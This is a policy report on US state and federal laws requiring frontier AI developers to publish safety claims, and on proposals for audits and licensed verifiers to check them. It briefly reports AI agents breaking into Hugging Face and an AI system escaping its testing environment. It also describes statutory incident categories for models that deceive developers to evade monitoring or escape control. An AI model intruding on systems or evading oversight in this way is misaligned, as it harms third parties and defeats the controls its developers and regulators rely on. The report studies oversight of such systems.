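# Will governments require independent verification of AI developers' safety claims?

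## What AI developers must report today and who checks it

Independent verification of AI safety claims means that someone other than the developer checks what the developer has said about its model's dangers and its own precautions. These claims come from a small group of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that build the most capable general-purpose models. Before releasing a model, these companies test whether it could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon. They choose safeguards based on the results and publish an account of the tests and safeguards. Some governments now require them to publish. California has done so since January 2026, New York will from 1 January 2027, and the European Union has comparable rules. Far fewer governments require an outsider to check the claims. Illinois became the first American state to do so with a July 2026 law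 that requires the largest developers to undergo annual outside audits from 2028.

Self-reporting here means a disclosure a developer makes about itself, voluntary or legally required, that no outsider has to check. A verification mandate is a legal requirement that someone other than the developer check its claims or models.

### From pledges to statutes

The present rules began as promises that carried no penalty for breaking them. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, told the White House that they would test their systems before release, partly with outside experts, and report publicly on what the systems could do. In May 2024, around the time of a summit in Seoul, a larger group signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the number of signatories at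 20. The signatories promised to publish safety frameworks, which are plans for finding, measuring and reducing catastrophic risks, and to hold back any model whose risks they could not bring below thresholds they set themselves.

California turned part of this into law. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a tougher bill, SB 1047, in September 2024, then signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. His office's announcement, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), presented the act as a way to build public trust without slowing innovation. The legislature said it was needed because the quality of reporting varied too much between companies, although the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?* describes much of the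 statute as codifying what the companies already claimed to do, and notes that Anthropic endorsed the final version for roughly that reason.

New York's law is now nearly the same as California's. The legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the amendments replaced much of the text with language from California's law. Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

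Lawmakers in both states considered requiring outside evaluation but dropped the idea. The first version of RAISE included such a requirement, which met fierce opposition and was absent from the signed law. California legislators added one to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote. CSIS points out that both laws instead require developers to disclose whether they used outside evaluators.

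### Who must report, and what

Both laws apply to frontier models, which are general-purpose models trained using more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Anyone who trains one is a frontier developer. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Brookings estimates that five to eight companies meet this definition.

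The risks in question are narrow too. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the enacted text in a database of AI laws, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also take one of these forms:

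- the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- the model, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- the model evades the control of its developer or user.

New York uses the same definition, which doesn't cover a chatbot that harms its users one at a time or a model that floods an election with propaganda.

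For risks of this kind a large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework (the statutes call it a "frontier AI framework"). The document has to describe how the company:

- sets and assesses the capability thresholds at which a model could become dangerous;
- applies safeguards once a model reaches them;
- reviews the adequacy of those safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively in-house;
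- uses third parties to assess risks and safeguards;
- draws on national, international and industry standards;
- protects unreleased model weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model, from theft;
- identifies and responds to safety incidents;
- manages risks from its own internal use of its models;
- governs itself so that all this happens;
- revises the framework.

The company must review the framework yearly and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

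The California bill sets no particular standards for the disclosures on that list, according to an analysis by State Assembly staff. Developers have to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risk, so a company with lax thresholds can satisfy the duty to publish as fully as one with strict thresholds. The list also omits the Seoul promise to hold back a model that is too dangerous, so the statutes require less than the pledges did. But a developer that breaks its own published framework now breaks the law, whereas breaking a pledge was never illegal. Because companies choose what to write in their frameworks, this will probably push their lawyers towards vague ones. New York's wording leaves them slightly less room, since the framework there must describe "in detail" how the company handles each subject.

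Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must publish a second document, the transparency report, when it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report states basic facts such as the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its framework. It may put all this in a system card, the long technical document that companies already publish alongside new models. The report is due at release, so outside readers may first see the safety results on the day the public gets the model. They see only summaries, and the underlying test records stay with the company. The company may also redact the report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, provided it explains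 the redactions and keeps the full version for five years.

A company doesn't have to produce a transparency report for a model it uses only internally, because the requirement applies when it makes a model available to others. Large developers instead send the state a confidential summary of any risk assessment of their internal models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. California lets the developer choose that other schedule, while New York requires the regulator's agreement.

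### Incidents, penalties and false statements

Developers must also report what the laws call critical safety incidents, of which there are four kinds:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and does harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results;
- a model deceives its own developer in order to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

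In California, developers must report an incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. In New York, they must report it to a new office inside the Department of Financial Services within 72 hours. That period starts once the developer knows enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, so a company cannot extend the deadline by delaying its formal conclusion. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, both states require a report within 24 hours to an appropriate authority, such as the police.

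These definitions leave out many incidents. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An intrusion that injures nobody and does less than a billion dollars of damage is reportable only if it fits the deception category, and a company's lawyers could dispute at length whether it does. The public will not be able to check their judgment, because California and New York exempt incident reports from public-records law. California's first annual summary of anonymised, aggregated incidents is due from January 2027, and New York's from January 2028.

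A developer that lies in any of these documents runs a legal risk. Both statutes forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and forbid large developers from misstating how far they comply with their own frameworks. The ban does not cover statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. Only the state attorney general can sue for the penalty. In California, it is at most $1 million per violation. In New York, it is at most $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one, down from the $10 million and $30 million that the legislature originally passed, according to Brookings. A million dollars is 0.2% of the annual revenue of the smallest company that counts as large. Smaller frontier developers are under the same ban on false statements about catastrophic risk, but the penalty clauses for such statements name only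 large developers.

The attorney general must suspect a violation before bringing a case. SB 53 aims to encourage reports by protecting employees who work on these risks if they disclose a danger or a violation, and by requiring large developers to run an anonymous internal channel for them. RAISE has no such protections, but New York's attorney general has invited AI workers to use her office's existing confidential portal, according to the local news report *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026).

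A visible accident can also prompt a state to examine a developer's claims. After the Hugging Face break-in, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation, and at the end of September he served OpenAI with a subpoena, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued in November. The office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) describes the allegation that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) also reports that the company is accused of making deceptive safety claims, and CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) adds that Bonta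 accuses it of stonewalling state investigators. No court has ruled on these allegations yet. Still, the case gives a fair idea of how a state comes to examine a developer's claims under the present system. The lawsuit came four months after agents broke into another company's computers, and a false statement that harmed no one would not have led to an investigation or a lawsuit.

New York is building something closer to a standing regulator. Large developers must register with the new office, renew their registration every two years and share its running costs. The office can also require further reporting by rule. It made its first full-time hire only in September 2026 (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026) and opened registration that autumn (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). In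 November, the attorney general created a separate unit to enforce state AI laws and investigate potential harms (StateScoop, *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement*, 2026).

### One claim that nobody has to check

SB 53 and RAISE require developers to publish claims about their safety testing, but no one else has to check whether those claims are true. For example, a developer might report that it tested whether a new model could help with biological weapons before releasing it, and that the model stayed below the danger threshold in the developer's own framework.

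Some of an outsider's questions are factual, such as whether the tests took place, whether the testers used the released version or an earlier one that the company then kept training, and whether they ran every test the framework requires. Even if the answers are reassuring, the testers may have made only a weak attempt to draw out the model's abilities, or the threshold may be so high that no plausible model would cross it. The company's statement would then be true, but the reader would learn very little from it, and the ban on false statements does not obviously cover it.

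*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes the law more favourably. It says SB 53 trusts companies to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, while empowering government bodies to verify the claims. The first part is plainly right, but the second gives the statute as enacted too much credit. The Office of Emergency Services receives reports and the attorney general can sue, though neither has a routine duty to test a model or inspect a developer's records. The report itself concludes that California will need to strengthen its system for evaluation and assessment.

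### A ladder of checks

Proposals to close this gap differ in how much of the judgement they would leave to the developer. The table orders them on that basis, using the biological-weapons claim as an example.

| Rung | What happens | What it settles about the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pledge | The developer promises to test and to publish | Nothing beyond the developer's word |
| Compulsory disclosure | The law makes the developer publish its framework and results and report incidents | That a statement exists, and that the developer is liable if it is false |
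| Compliance audit | An outsider checks whether the developer follows its own framework and the law | Whether the promised tests took place, and on which version |
| Adequacy assessment | An outsider judges whether the framework and safeguards are good enough | Whether the tests could have found the danger, and whether the threshold makes sense |
| Government testing | Officials run their own tests on the model | Whether the result holds up when someone else looks |
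| Approval before release | The developer may not release the model until a regulator agrees | Whether the public gets the model at all |

The first two rungs are self-reporting. The other four involve an outside party, and they become verification mandates only when the law requires them, since a company can also choose to hire an auditor or invite officials in. CSIS reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI all have agreements under which the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluates models before release. This government testing is voluntary, and a June 2026 executive order on early federal access to models kept it voluntary.

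A higher rung does not guarantee a better check. An auditor with months of access to a company's staff and records might learn more than a government team with only a login for a week. Separate from its rung, each check has an assurance level, a grade for how much confidence it can give, which depends on its access, depth and duration. Another choice is who does the checking, which could be a public agency, a firm that the developer picks and pays, or an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body that the government licenses to assess AI developers.

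Federal law could preempt, or override, any of the state laws. SB 53 expressly does not apply where federal law preempts it, and in March 2026 the Trump administration recommended that Congress override state AI laws it considers cumbersome.

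## The case for compulsory outside audits, and the Illinois law that requires them

The case for compulsory audits starts from the fact that some of the evidence behind developers' safety claims cannot safely be made public. To check a developer's claim that its model gives no dangerous help with biological weapons, an outsider would need the questions the testers asked, the model's answers and a record of how hard the testers tried. Publishing those answers could help someone make a weapon, and other records would expose trade secrets or gaps in the company's security. A disclosure law therefore could not safely require developers to publish all this evidence, but an auditor bound to confidentiality can read it and publish only a conclusion.

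Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) make this argument in most detail in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They want outsiders with "deep, secure access to non-public information" to verify developers' safety and security claims and evaluate their systems and practices against relevant standards. They point out that published documents rarely give the exact conditions of a test or reveal whether the company softened or withheld a bad result. Companies in other fields already open confidential records to financial auditors, prospective buyers and product-testing laboratories.

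The other half of the case concerns incentives. Miles Brundage, the lead author, worked on policy at OpenAI before he founded AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of the top AI companies, as Fortune (2026) reported in January. Brundage argues in *The Launch of AVERI* that people can disagree completely about how dangerous AI is and still agree that "it doesn't make sense for companies to check their own homework". A company's tests can be biased even if no one lies. The people who test a model know that a bad result may delay its launch, and that knowledge can influence the many small decisions they make, such as how long to keep testing.

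These are reasons to have audits, but not necessarily to make them compulsory. To speed adoption, Brundage and colleagues recommend clearer rules on insurance for AI risks and audit requirements in government purchasing, rather than a general legal duty. They also describe problems with leaving audits to the companies. Developers now admit outside assessors under private contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees, and can influence when the assessment happens, what it covers and what comes out. A developer that expects a bad result can choose not to invite anyone, so a voluntary system will tend to miss the companies that most need checking.

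Steve Wimmer of the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that supports the Illinois law, said that it "replaces blind trust with verifiable disclosure", in a statement published by the Illinois Senate Democrats. Anthropic's head of state and local government relations, Cesar Fernandez, said in WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill* that it would help set a baseline for every leading developer. A company that already pays for outside checks has a commercial reason to want its rivals to pay for them too. *Frontier AI Auditing* was written partly by people who also have a stake, since they work at organisations such as METR and Apollo Research that assess frontier models and could be candidates for the work. These interests don't make the argument wrong, but they do make the support weaker evidence than it looks.

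### Eight weeks from amendment to signature

Senator Mary Edly-Allen, a Democrat, filed the first of four floor amendments to Senate Bill 315 on 11 May 2026. The bill had sponsors from both parties and passed the Senate by 52 votes to 5 on 21 May and the House by 110 to 0 on 27 May, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois Governor signed Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)* (2026). He said that Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation", the Daily Herald reported.

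Anthropic describes itself as the first AI lab to support the bill. OpenAI endorsed it later, after the two companies had backed opposing bills in Illinois that spring. Fortune (2026) reported in April that OpenAI supported SB 3444, which would have shielded frontier developers from liability for deaths or serious injuries to 100 or more people, or for more than $1 billion in property damage. Anthropic opposed SB 3444. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, by late May OpenAI was calling the near-identical laws in California, New York and Illinois a foundation for a national standard, a strategy it named "reverse federalism".

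The trade associations opposed the bill and objected mainly to its audit clause. In *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, Bos (2026) testified for NetChoice that the clause created "an impossible compliance obligation on an unrealistic timeline". After the bill passed, the Computer & Communications Industry Association asked Pritzker to veto it, again because of the audits (*Veto Request Illinois SB 315*, 2026). Chamber of Progress, which lists Google, Apple and Amazon as partners, also wrote to Illinois opposing the bill. All three complained that certified auditors, agreed methods and accepted safety standards did not exist yet.

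*Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, calls that complaint weak. The legislature partly addressed it by delaying the first audits until 2028, which MultiState says leaves about a year and a half to build the necessary expertise.

Ninia Linero of TechNet, another trade group, told a Senate committee that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certifications to guide them, according to WTTW News' *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*. Her objection would be strong if auditors had to decide whether a model was safe enough. The law Illinois enacted requires much less of them, which weakens her objection but also means the public will learn less from a clean audit.

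### What the auditor must do

The enrolled text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies the audit requirement to large frontier developers, a term it defines the same way California and New York do. The requirement begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later.

The duty to write and follow a safety framework also begins on 1 January 2028, a year after most of the act takes effect. Companies will therefore have no earlier record of complying with the Illinois requirement for the first auditors to examine. The act requires companies to retain an auditor every year but sets no deadline for the auditor's report, so the public might not see one until late in 2028 or afterwards.

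The auditor checks compliance with "the requirements of this Section", meaning Section 10 of the act. Law firms have described the audit's scope differently. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) refers to the obligations of the whole act, while DLA Piper (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* tie the audit to the section on frameworks. The enrolled text supports the narrower reading. Section 10 covers the framework, the transparency reports, the confidential summaries about internal models and the ban on false statements. The audit does not cover the duty to report critical safety incidents (Section 15) or the protections for whistleblowers (Section 20).

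In a case like the Hugging Face break-in, an Illinois auditor could only ask whether OpenAI followed the incident procedure in its own framework, not whether it should have reported the break-in to the state.

The ban on false statements, however, lets the audit cover more than its critics sometimes acknowledge. An auditor can compare the published summary of a biological-weapons test with the test logs and determine, for example, whether the summary left out an unfavorable result. Nobody in California or New York has a duty to check such facts.

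The auditor's report has to cover:

- whether the developer has "substantially complied" with Section 10;
- any material deviations, the reasons for them, and recommendations for better compliance;
- the developer's internal controls, in detail, including whether it has put senior people in charge and given them real authority;
- the auditor's methods, the information reviewed, the people involved and their conflicts of interest.

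The lead auditor signs it. The words "substantially" and "material" leave the auditor to decide which lapses are too small to mention.

**Access.** The developer must provide "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever it has published under the act. It may require the auditor to read them on its premises, and may restrict note-taking and copying. The act doesn't mention interviews with staff or tests on the model itself, although Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to interview staff and have access to the model's internals. The act doesn't name anyone to settle disputes over what is reasonably necessary. It also sets no assurance level, so two audits of very different depth could both satisfy it.

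**Independence.** The Illinois law bars developers and auditors from having a financial interest in each other, and bars developers from making payment depend on the audit's result. But the developer still chooses and pays its auditor, and can replace a strict one with a more lenient one the following year. Brundage and colleagues would add standard contract terms to stop companies from shopping around for auditors, and cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and developers, neither of which Illinois requires.

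The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with people who understand frontier-model safety. No state body licenses or approves auditors. Senator John Curran, a Republican, complained in committee that he saw nothing to stop his "next-door neighbor" from doing the job. WTTW reports that lawmakers then clarified who may audit, in amendments that drew on requests and recommendations from the state's emergency management agency, the advocacy group Secure AI Project, Senate Republicans and Anthropic, which is itself subject to the audits. The experience now required is a real test, though not a very demanding one. Curran later signed on as a co-sponsor.

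**Publication.** Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report, and send the redacted copy to the emergency management agency and the attorney general. It may redact the report on the same grounds as its transparency reports, and must likewise explain the redactions.

Officials can ask for access to the report, but the act gives it to them "with redactions" too. Another clause exempts any unredacted audit report in officials' possession from public-records requests, even though no clause entitles them to one. The attorney general would presumably have to obtain it through an investigation. The state could therefore know little more about an audit done on its behalf than a reader of the company's website.

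A developer that fails to get the audit faces civil penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, the same scale as New York's. Only the attorney general can sue. A critical audit is not itself a violation, but it could provide evidence of one. The act sets no penalty for an auditor who does careless work.

Illinois has also tried to preserve the audit requirement in case the federal government adopts its own rules. A developer may satisfy the state law by following a federal rule that the state's emergency management agency has designated as equivalent, but the agency may designate only a rule that requires independent audits. That clause would not help if Congress preempted the state law outright.

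### A weak framework, faithfully followed

The auditor measures the company against a document the company wrote, and Illinois, like California, lets the company decide how strict that document is.

Suppose a developer classifies a model as dangerous in biology if it "reliably" gives a complete and correct recipe for a listed pathogen, meaning in at least 50 of 100 attempts. Two employees run the test once before each release, with the model's ordinary refusals switched on. The next model gives the full recipe in 6 of 100 attempts. The company announces that the model is below its threshold and releases it without extra safeguards.

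| What Section 10 requires | What the auditor finds |
|---|---|
| A published framework that describes how the company sets and assesses its thresholds | The framework gives a number and a method |
| The company follows its framework | Logs show 100 attempts on the version that the company released |
| The framework describes how test results lead to safeguards | It calls for extra safeguards at 50 or above, and the score was 6 |
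| A published summary of the assessment and its result | The summary matches the logs |
| No materially false or misleading statement | The model is indeed below the company's threshold |

The company has complied with every requirement. Yet if each attempt has a 6% chance of success, someone who asks 20 times has about a 71% chance of getting the recipe at least once (1 − 0.94^20). Someone who finds a way around the refusals will probably do better. The auditor could object if the company also claimed that its model cannot help anyone make a pathogen, because that would be false, but a careful lawyer would include only the true statement about the threshold.

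A stricter developer could easily look worse. If a rival promised monthly tests by an outside laboratory, with the model's refusals removed, and missed two of the twelve, its auditor might well report a material deviation, and the attorney general could seek a penalty. Anyone who compared the two audit reports without reading the frameworks behind them would put more trust in the less strict company.

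Brundage and colleagues, who support audits, warn that auditing could turn into "a checkbox exercise". They want auditors to judge a company against both its own policies and industry best practice, and to choose their own measures instead of accepting the company's. That would be an adequacy assessment, which Illinois does not require. Fernandez told Capitol News Illinois that Anthropic hoped other states and the federal government would build on the law.

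A better defence of compliance audits than calling them a first step is that auditors can check what the public can't. Anyone who reads a company's published framework can see that 50 out of 100 is a ridiculous threshold and say so, but they can't see whether the company did what it promised. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the change as a move from making companies document how they manage risk to making them show that the process works as intended.

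This reply is reasonable, but it depends on the framework being specific. If the company had written only that it would "use appropriate methods to look for meaningful assistance", the public would have no number to criticise and the auditor would struggle to find a deviation. Illinois left out New York's requirement to describe each subject "in detail". The audit therefore works best on companies that have already made precise promises, and it gives other companies another reason to avoid making them.

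### Other states

Legislatures in California and New York considered compulsory audits before Illinois did. According to California State Assembly staff, amendments to SB 1047, the 2024 bill that Governor Newsom vetoed, would have required third-party audits from 2028, the year Illinois later chose. New York's RAISE Act lost its audit clause during months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights.

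New York Senator Andrew Gounardes tried to restore the audit requirement on 15 May 2026, six days before the Illinois Senate voted. His bill, S10373, would make large frontier developers hire a "third party verifier" every year. The verifier would check whether the company had followed its framework, whether its redactions were lawful, and whether its statements to the public and to officials matched the verifier's findings (New York State Senate, 2026). It would also identify where the framework needed more "clarity and detail". This would partly address the problem of vague frameworks, but the verifier still could not fail a company for setting a precise but reckless threshold.

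The bill is tougher than the Illinois law in several other ways:

- Until 2029 a developer could choose any verifier without a financial stake in it, but from 1 January 2029 only one accredited by the state's AI oversight office.
- The office could withdraw accreditation, and could bar a verifier's staff from taking jobs at frontier developers for a time after they leave.
- State regulations would fix the access that developers must give.
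- The verifier, rather than the developer, would publish the summary.
- The office and the attorney general could inspect the unredacted report on request.

S10373 went to the Senate's Committee on Internet and Technology the day Gounardes introduced it. Neither it nor A11636, the verifier bill in the Assembly, has become law. New York's two-year legislative session ends at the end of 2026, so supporters would have to reintroduce the bills in January 2027.

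In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed laws that create a framework for independent verification organizations and a state registry of AI auditors, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). On 7 December, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act. It would put evaluators inside large frontier developers, somewhat as nuclear regulators station inspectors at power plants. The state would assign the evaluators, so a company could not pick a friendly one.

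Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) cites the summer's accidents in arguing for the bill. It notes that it is unclear whether any recent incident, including the Hugging Face attack, met SB 53's threshold for reporting, and that much of what the public knows about these incidents came from companies that chose to disclose it. This gives supporters a stronger example than they had in January for the argument that companies should not grade their own homework.

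AB 1 would do much more than check whether a company follows its own document. Developers would have to assess their models for catastrophic risk before using them internally as well as before release. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that the state's Office of Emergency Services could order a company to suspend the training, use or release of a model. The bill would also cover more companies, because it defines a large frontier developer as one that spends more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development. *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentator's close reading of the bill, notes that it would also lower the computing threshold for a frontier model to 10^25 operations, a tenth of the present figure.

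The attorney general, Rob Bonta, is a sponsor of the bill, and the Assembly speaker, Robert Rivas, is a co-author. Mowshowitz strongly endorses it but expects it to need some technical repairs. He quotes praise from individual OpenAI employees, but this doesn't mean the company supports the bill. A companion bill in the state Senate, Josh Becker's SB 27, would require developers to publish monthly figures on how they divide their computing power between risk reduction, research and serving customers, and to have the figures independently verified. Both bills are at the first stage, and no committee has voted on either.

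## The case for licensed verifiers under a federal standard

A compliance audit can't catch a bad framework, so someone else would have to judge the framework itself. Legislators are badly placed to write the criteria. For example, if a statute set the passing score for a biological-weapons test, the score would probably be out of date before the law took effect.

Supporters of licensed verifiers want the government to decide what result is required and licensed independent verification organizations (IVOs) to work out how to check for it. An IVO that checked badly would lose its licence. An IVO could tell the government that a threshold of 50 successful recipes in 100 attempts is far too high, even if the company had kept to it.

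### Regulatory markets and the first state bills

The idea comes largely from Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. They proposed "regulatory markets" for AI in 2019 and developed the idea in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). They argue that governments lack the specialist knowledge to turn public demands into technical rules, while self-regulation leaves companies answerable to nobody. They therefore want governments to make companies buy regulatory services from licensed private regulators, which would compete to find better and cheaper ways of meeting the government's goals.

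This model is easiest to picture where the government can count the outcome. For self-driving cars, it could set a maximum accident rate and withdraw the licence of any private regulator whose clients' cars crashed too often. Nobody can keep a running count of AI catastrophes, which causes much of the difficulty with the model.

An early state version, California's SB 813, was introduced by Senator Jerry McNerney in 2025. It would originally have let approved private bodies certify AI models and given certified developers a defence against lawsuits over harm their models caused. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, backed the bill. Critics could fairly ask why a company should get legal protection after shopping around for a certifier. Virginia has been more cautious, and its SB 384 provides for a study of whether such a scheme is feasible.

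### Two tiers and two kinds of check

The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would make verification compulsory nationwide. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with two more sponsors from each party (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The bill's number is H.R. 9925 (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

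Every frontier developer would have to publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents. The outside checks apply to two groups of larger companies:

| | Large frontier developer | Very large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue over the past 36 months | More than $50 million | More than $5 billion |
| Spending on AI development over the same period | At least $1 billion | At least $10 billion |
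| Who checks | An auditor, who needs no licence | A licensed IVO, in addition to the auditor |
| What they check | Whether the company followed its own framework | Whether its framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards are good enough |
| How often | Every year | Continuously, with a report at least every six months |
| When the duty starts | A year after enactment | A year after the first IVO able to take on work gets its licence |

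A company falls into a tier only if it meets both the revenue test and the spending test. A company funded by investors with almost no sales would fall into neither tier, however much it spent. This looks like a mistake, because the bill is meant to cover models that companies use only in-house, and a developer could keep its strongest model for its own research. The official in charge may raise the thresholds but not lower them, so the bill has no easy way to cover smaller companies if cheaper training lets them build models with dangerous capabilities.

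The compliance audit is similar to the Illinois one, with the same bans on financial ties and on fees that depend on the result. The auditor also gets access to staff and computer systems, which the Illinois law does not mention. The federal government would set minimum requirements for frameworks, while Illinois lets the company decide how strict to be. But the federal auditor, unlike the Illinois one, would not check compliance with the ban on false statements.

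The main departure is the IVO's assessment of the very large developers, which must give the IVO unredacted records and access to staff and systems. The assessment also covers models they haven't released. The IVO sends each report to the company and the government at the same time, so the company can't negotiate the wording before officials see it. The report must describe any limits the company placed on what the IVO could examine. Officials may read the full version on request, a right that Illinois did not give its attorney general.

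The bill also defines a critical safety incident more broadly than the states do. Any loss of control over a frontier model counts, whether or not anyone is hurt, and the developer must report it within 72 hours. So OpenAI would probably have had to report its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican and one of the bill's sponsors, said an AI system's escape from its developer's testing environment that same week was the kind of incident that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors".

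### What happens when a verifier objects

Suppose an IVO finds that a new model gives more help with pathogens than the company's own tests suggested, and recommends stronger safeguards. The company has 14 days to tell the IVO what it will do. The IVO then has seven days to say whether that is enough. Within 30 days of receiving the original report, the company must send the government a summary of the findings, including the IVO's opinion, and publish its own summary and a redacted copy of the assessment.

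The July bill then becomes surprisingly weak, because its list of violations does not include declining to follow the IVO's advice. A developer can be fined up to $1 million per violation, with each day counting separately, for failing to hire an IVO, refusing it access or misrepresenting its findings. But a developer that replied on time and truthfully that it disagreed with the advice would seem to avoid a fine. Federal rules could still change this, since the bill calls for provisions on "circumstances mandating corrective action". A developer that ignored a written warning would also have a hard time in court after an accident.

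The government can step in if the danger is imminent, which the bill defines as "present or impending". An IVO that reaches this conclusion must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use:

- A provisional order needs only a preliminary determination and lasts up to 45 days. The company normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first.
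- A final order needs a written finding and lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it only on a new finding.
- Violating either kind of order costs up to $10 million a day, and a person who does so wilfully faces up to ten years in prison.

These are serious powers, but they leave out many risks that are not yet imminent. An IVO might conclude that a company's safeguards are poor and will become dangerous with next year's model. Continuous assessment should produce such warnings, but the July text doesn't require anyone to act on them. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, approves of the government's limited role, in which Commerce sets the licensing criteria and steps in only when catastrophe is imminent.

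### From the June draft to the July bill

The bill grew out of a much larger proposal. Obernolte and Trahan's discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), ranged from community colleges to the liquid cooling of computers. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* described the draft's rules on frontier models as the most important part for many developers. The July bill kept that part but changed much of it.

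Under the draft, licensed independent verification organizations would have assessed both compliance and adequacy in a single review. In July the sponsors split the two, which leaves companies below the very large tier with only a compliance audit by an unlicensed auditor.

The June draft's size tiers began at $50 million and $500 million in previous-year revenue, with no spending test. A company with $600 million in yearly revenue and modest research spending would have been a large developer under that draft, as it is in Illinois, but wouldn't be one under the July bill.

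The draft had a section protecting whistleblowers from retaliation, but the July bill has none. The bill lets any member of the public confidentially report a critical safety incident. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, notes that employees can use this channel but that nothing in the bill protects their jobs afterwards. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* slightly overstates the problem when it says whistleblowers have no way to report a violation.

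The June draft would have displaced state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The July bill has no time limit but displaces only state rules on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risks. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the targets. The narrower clause won over Public Knowledge, an advocacy group that had opposed the June draft, according to Capitol Releases.

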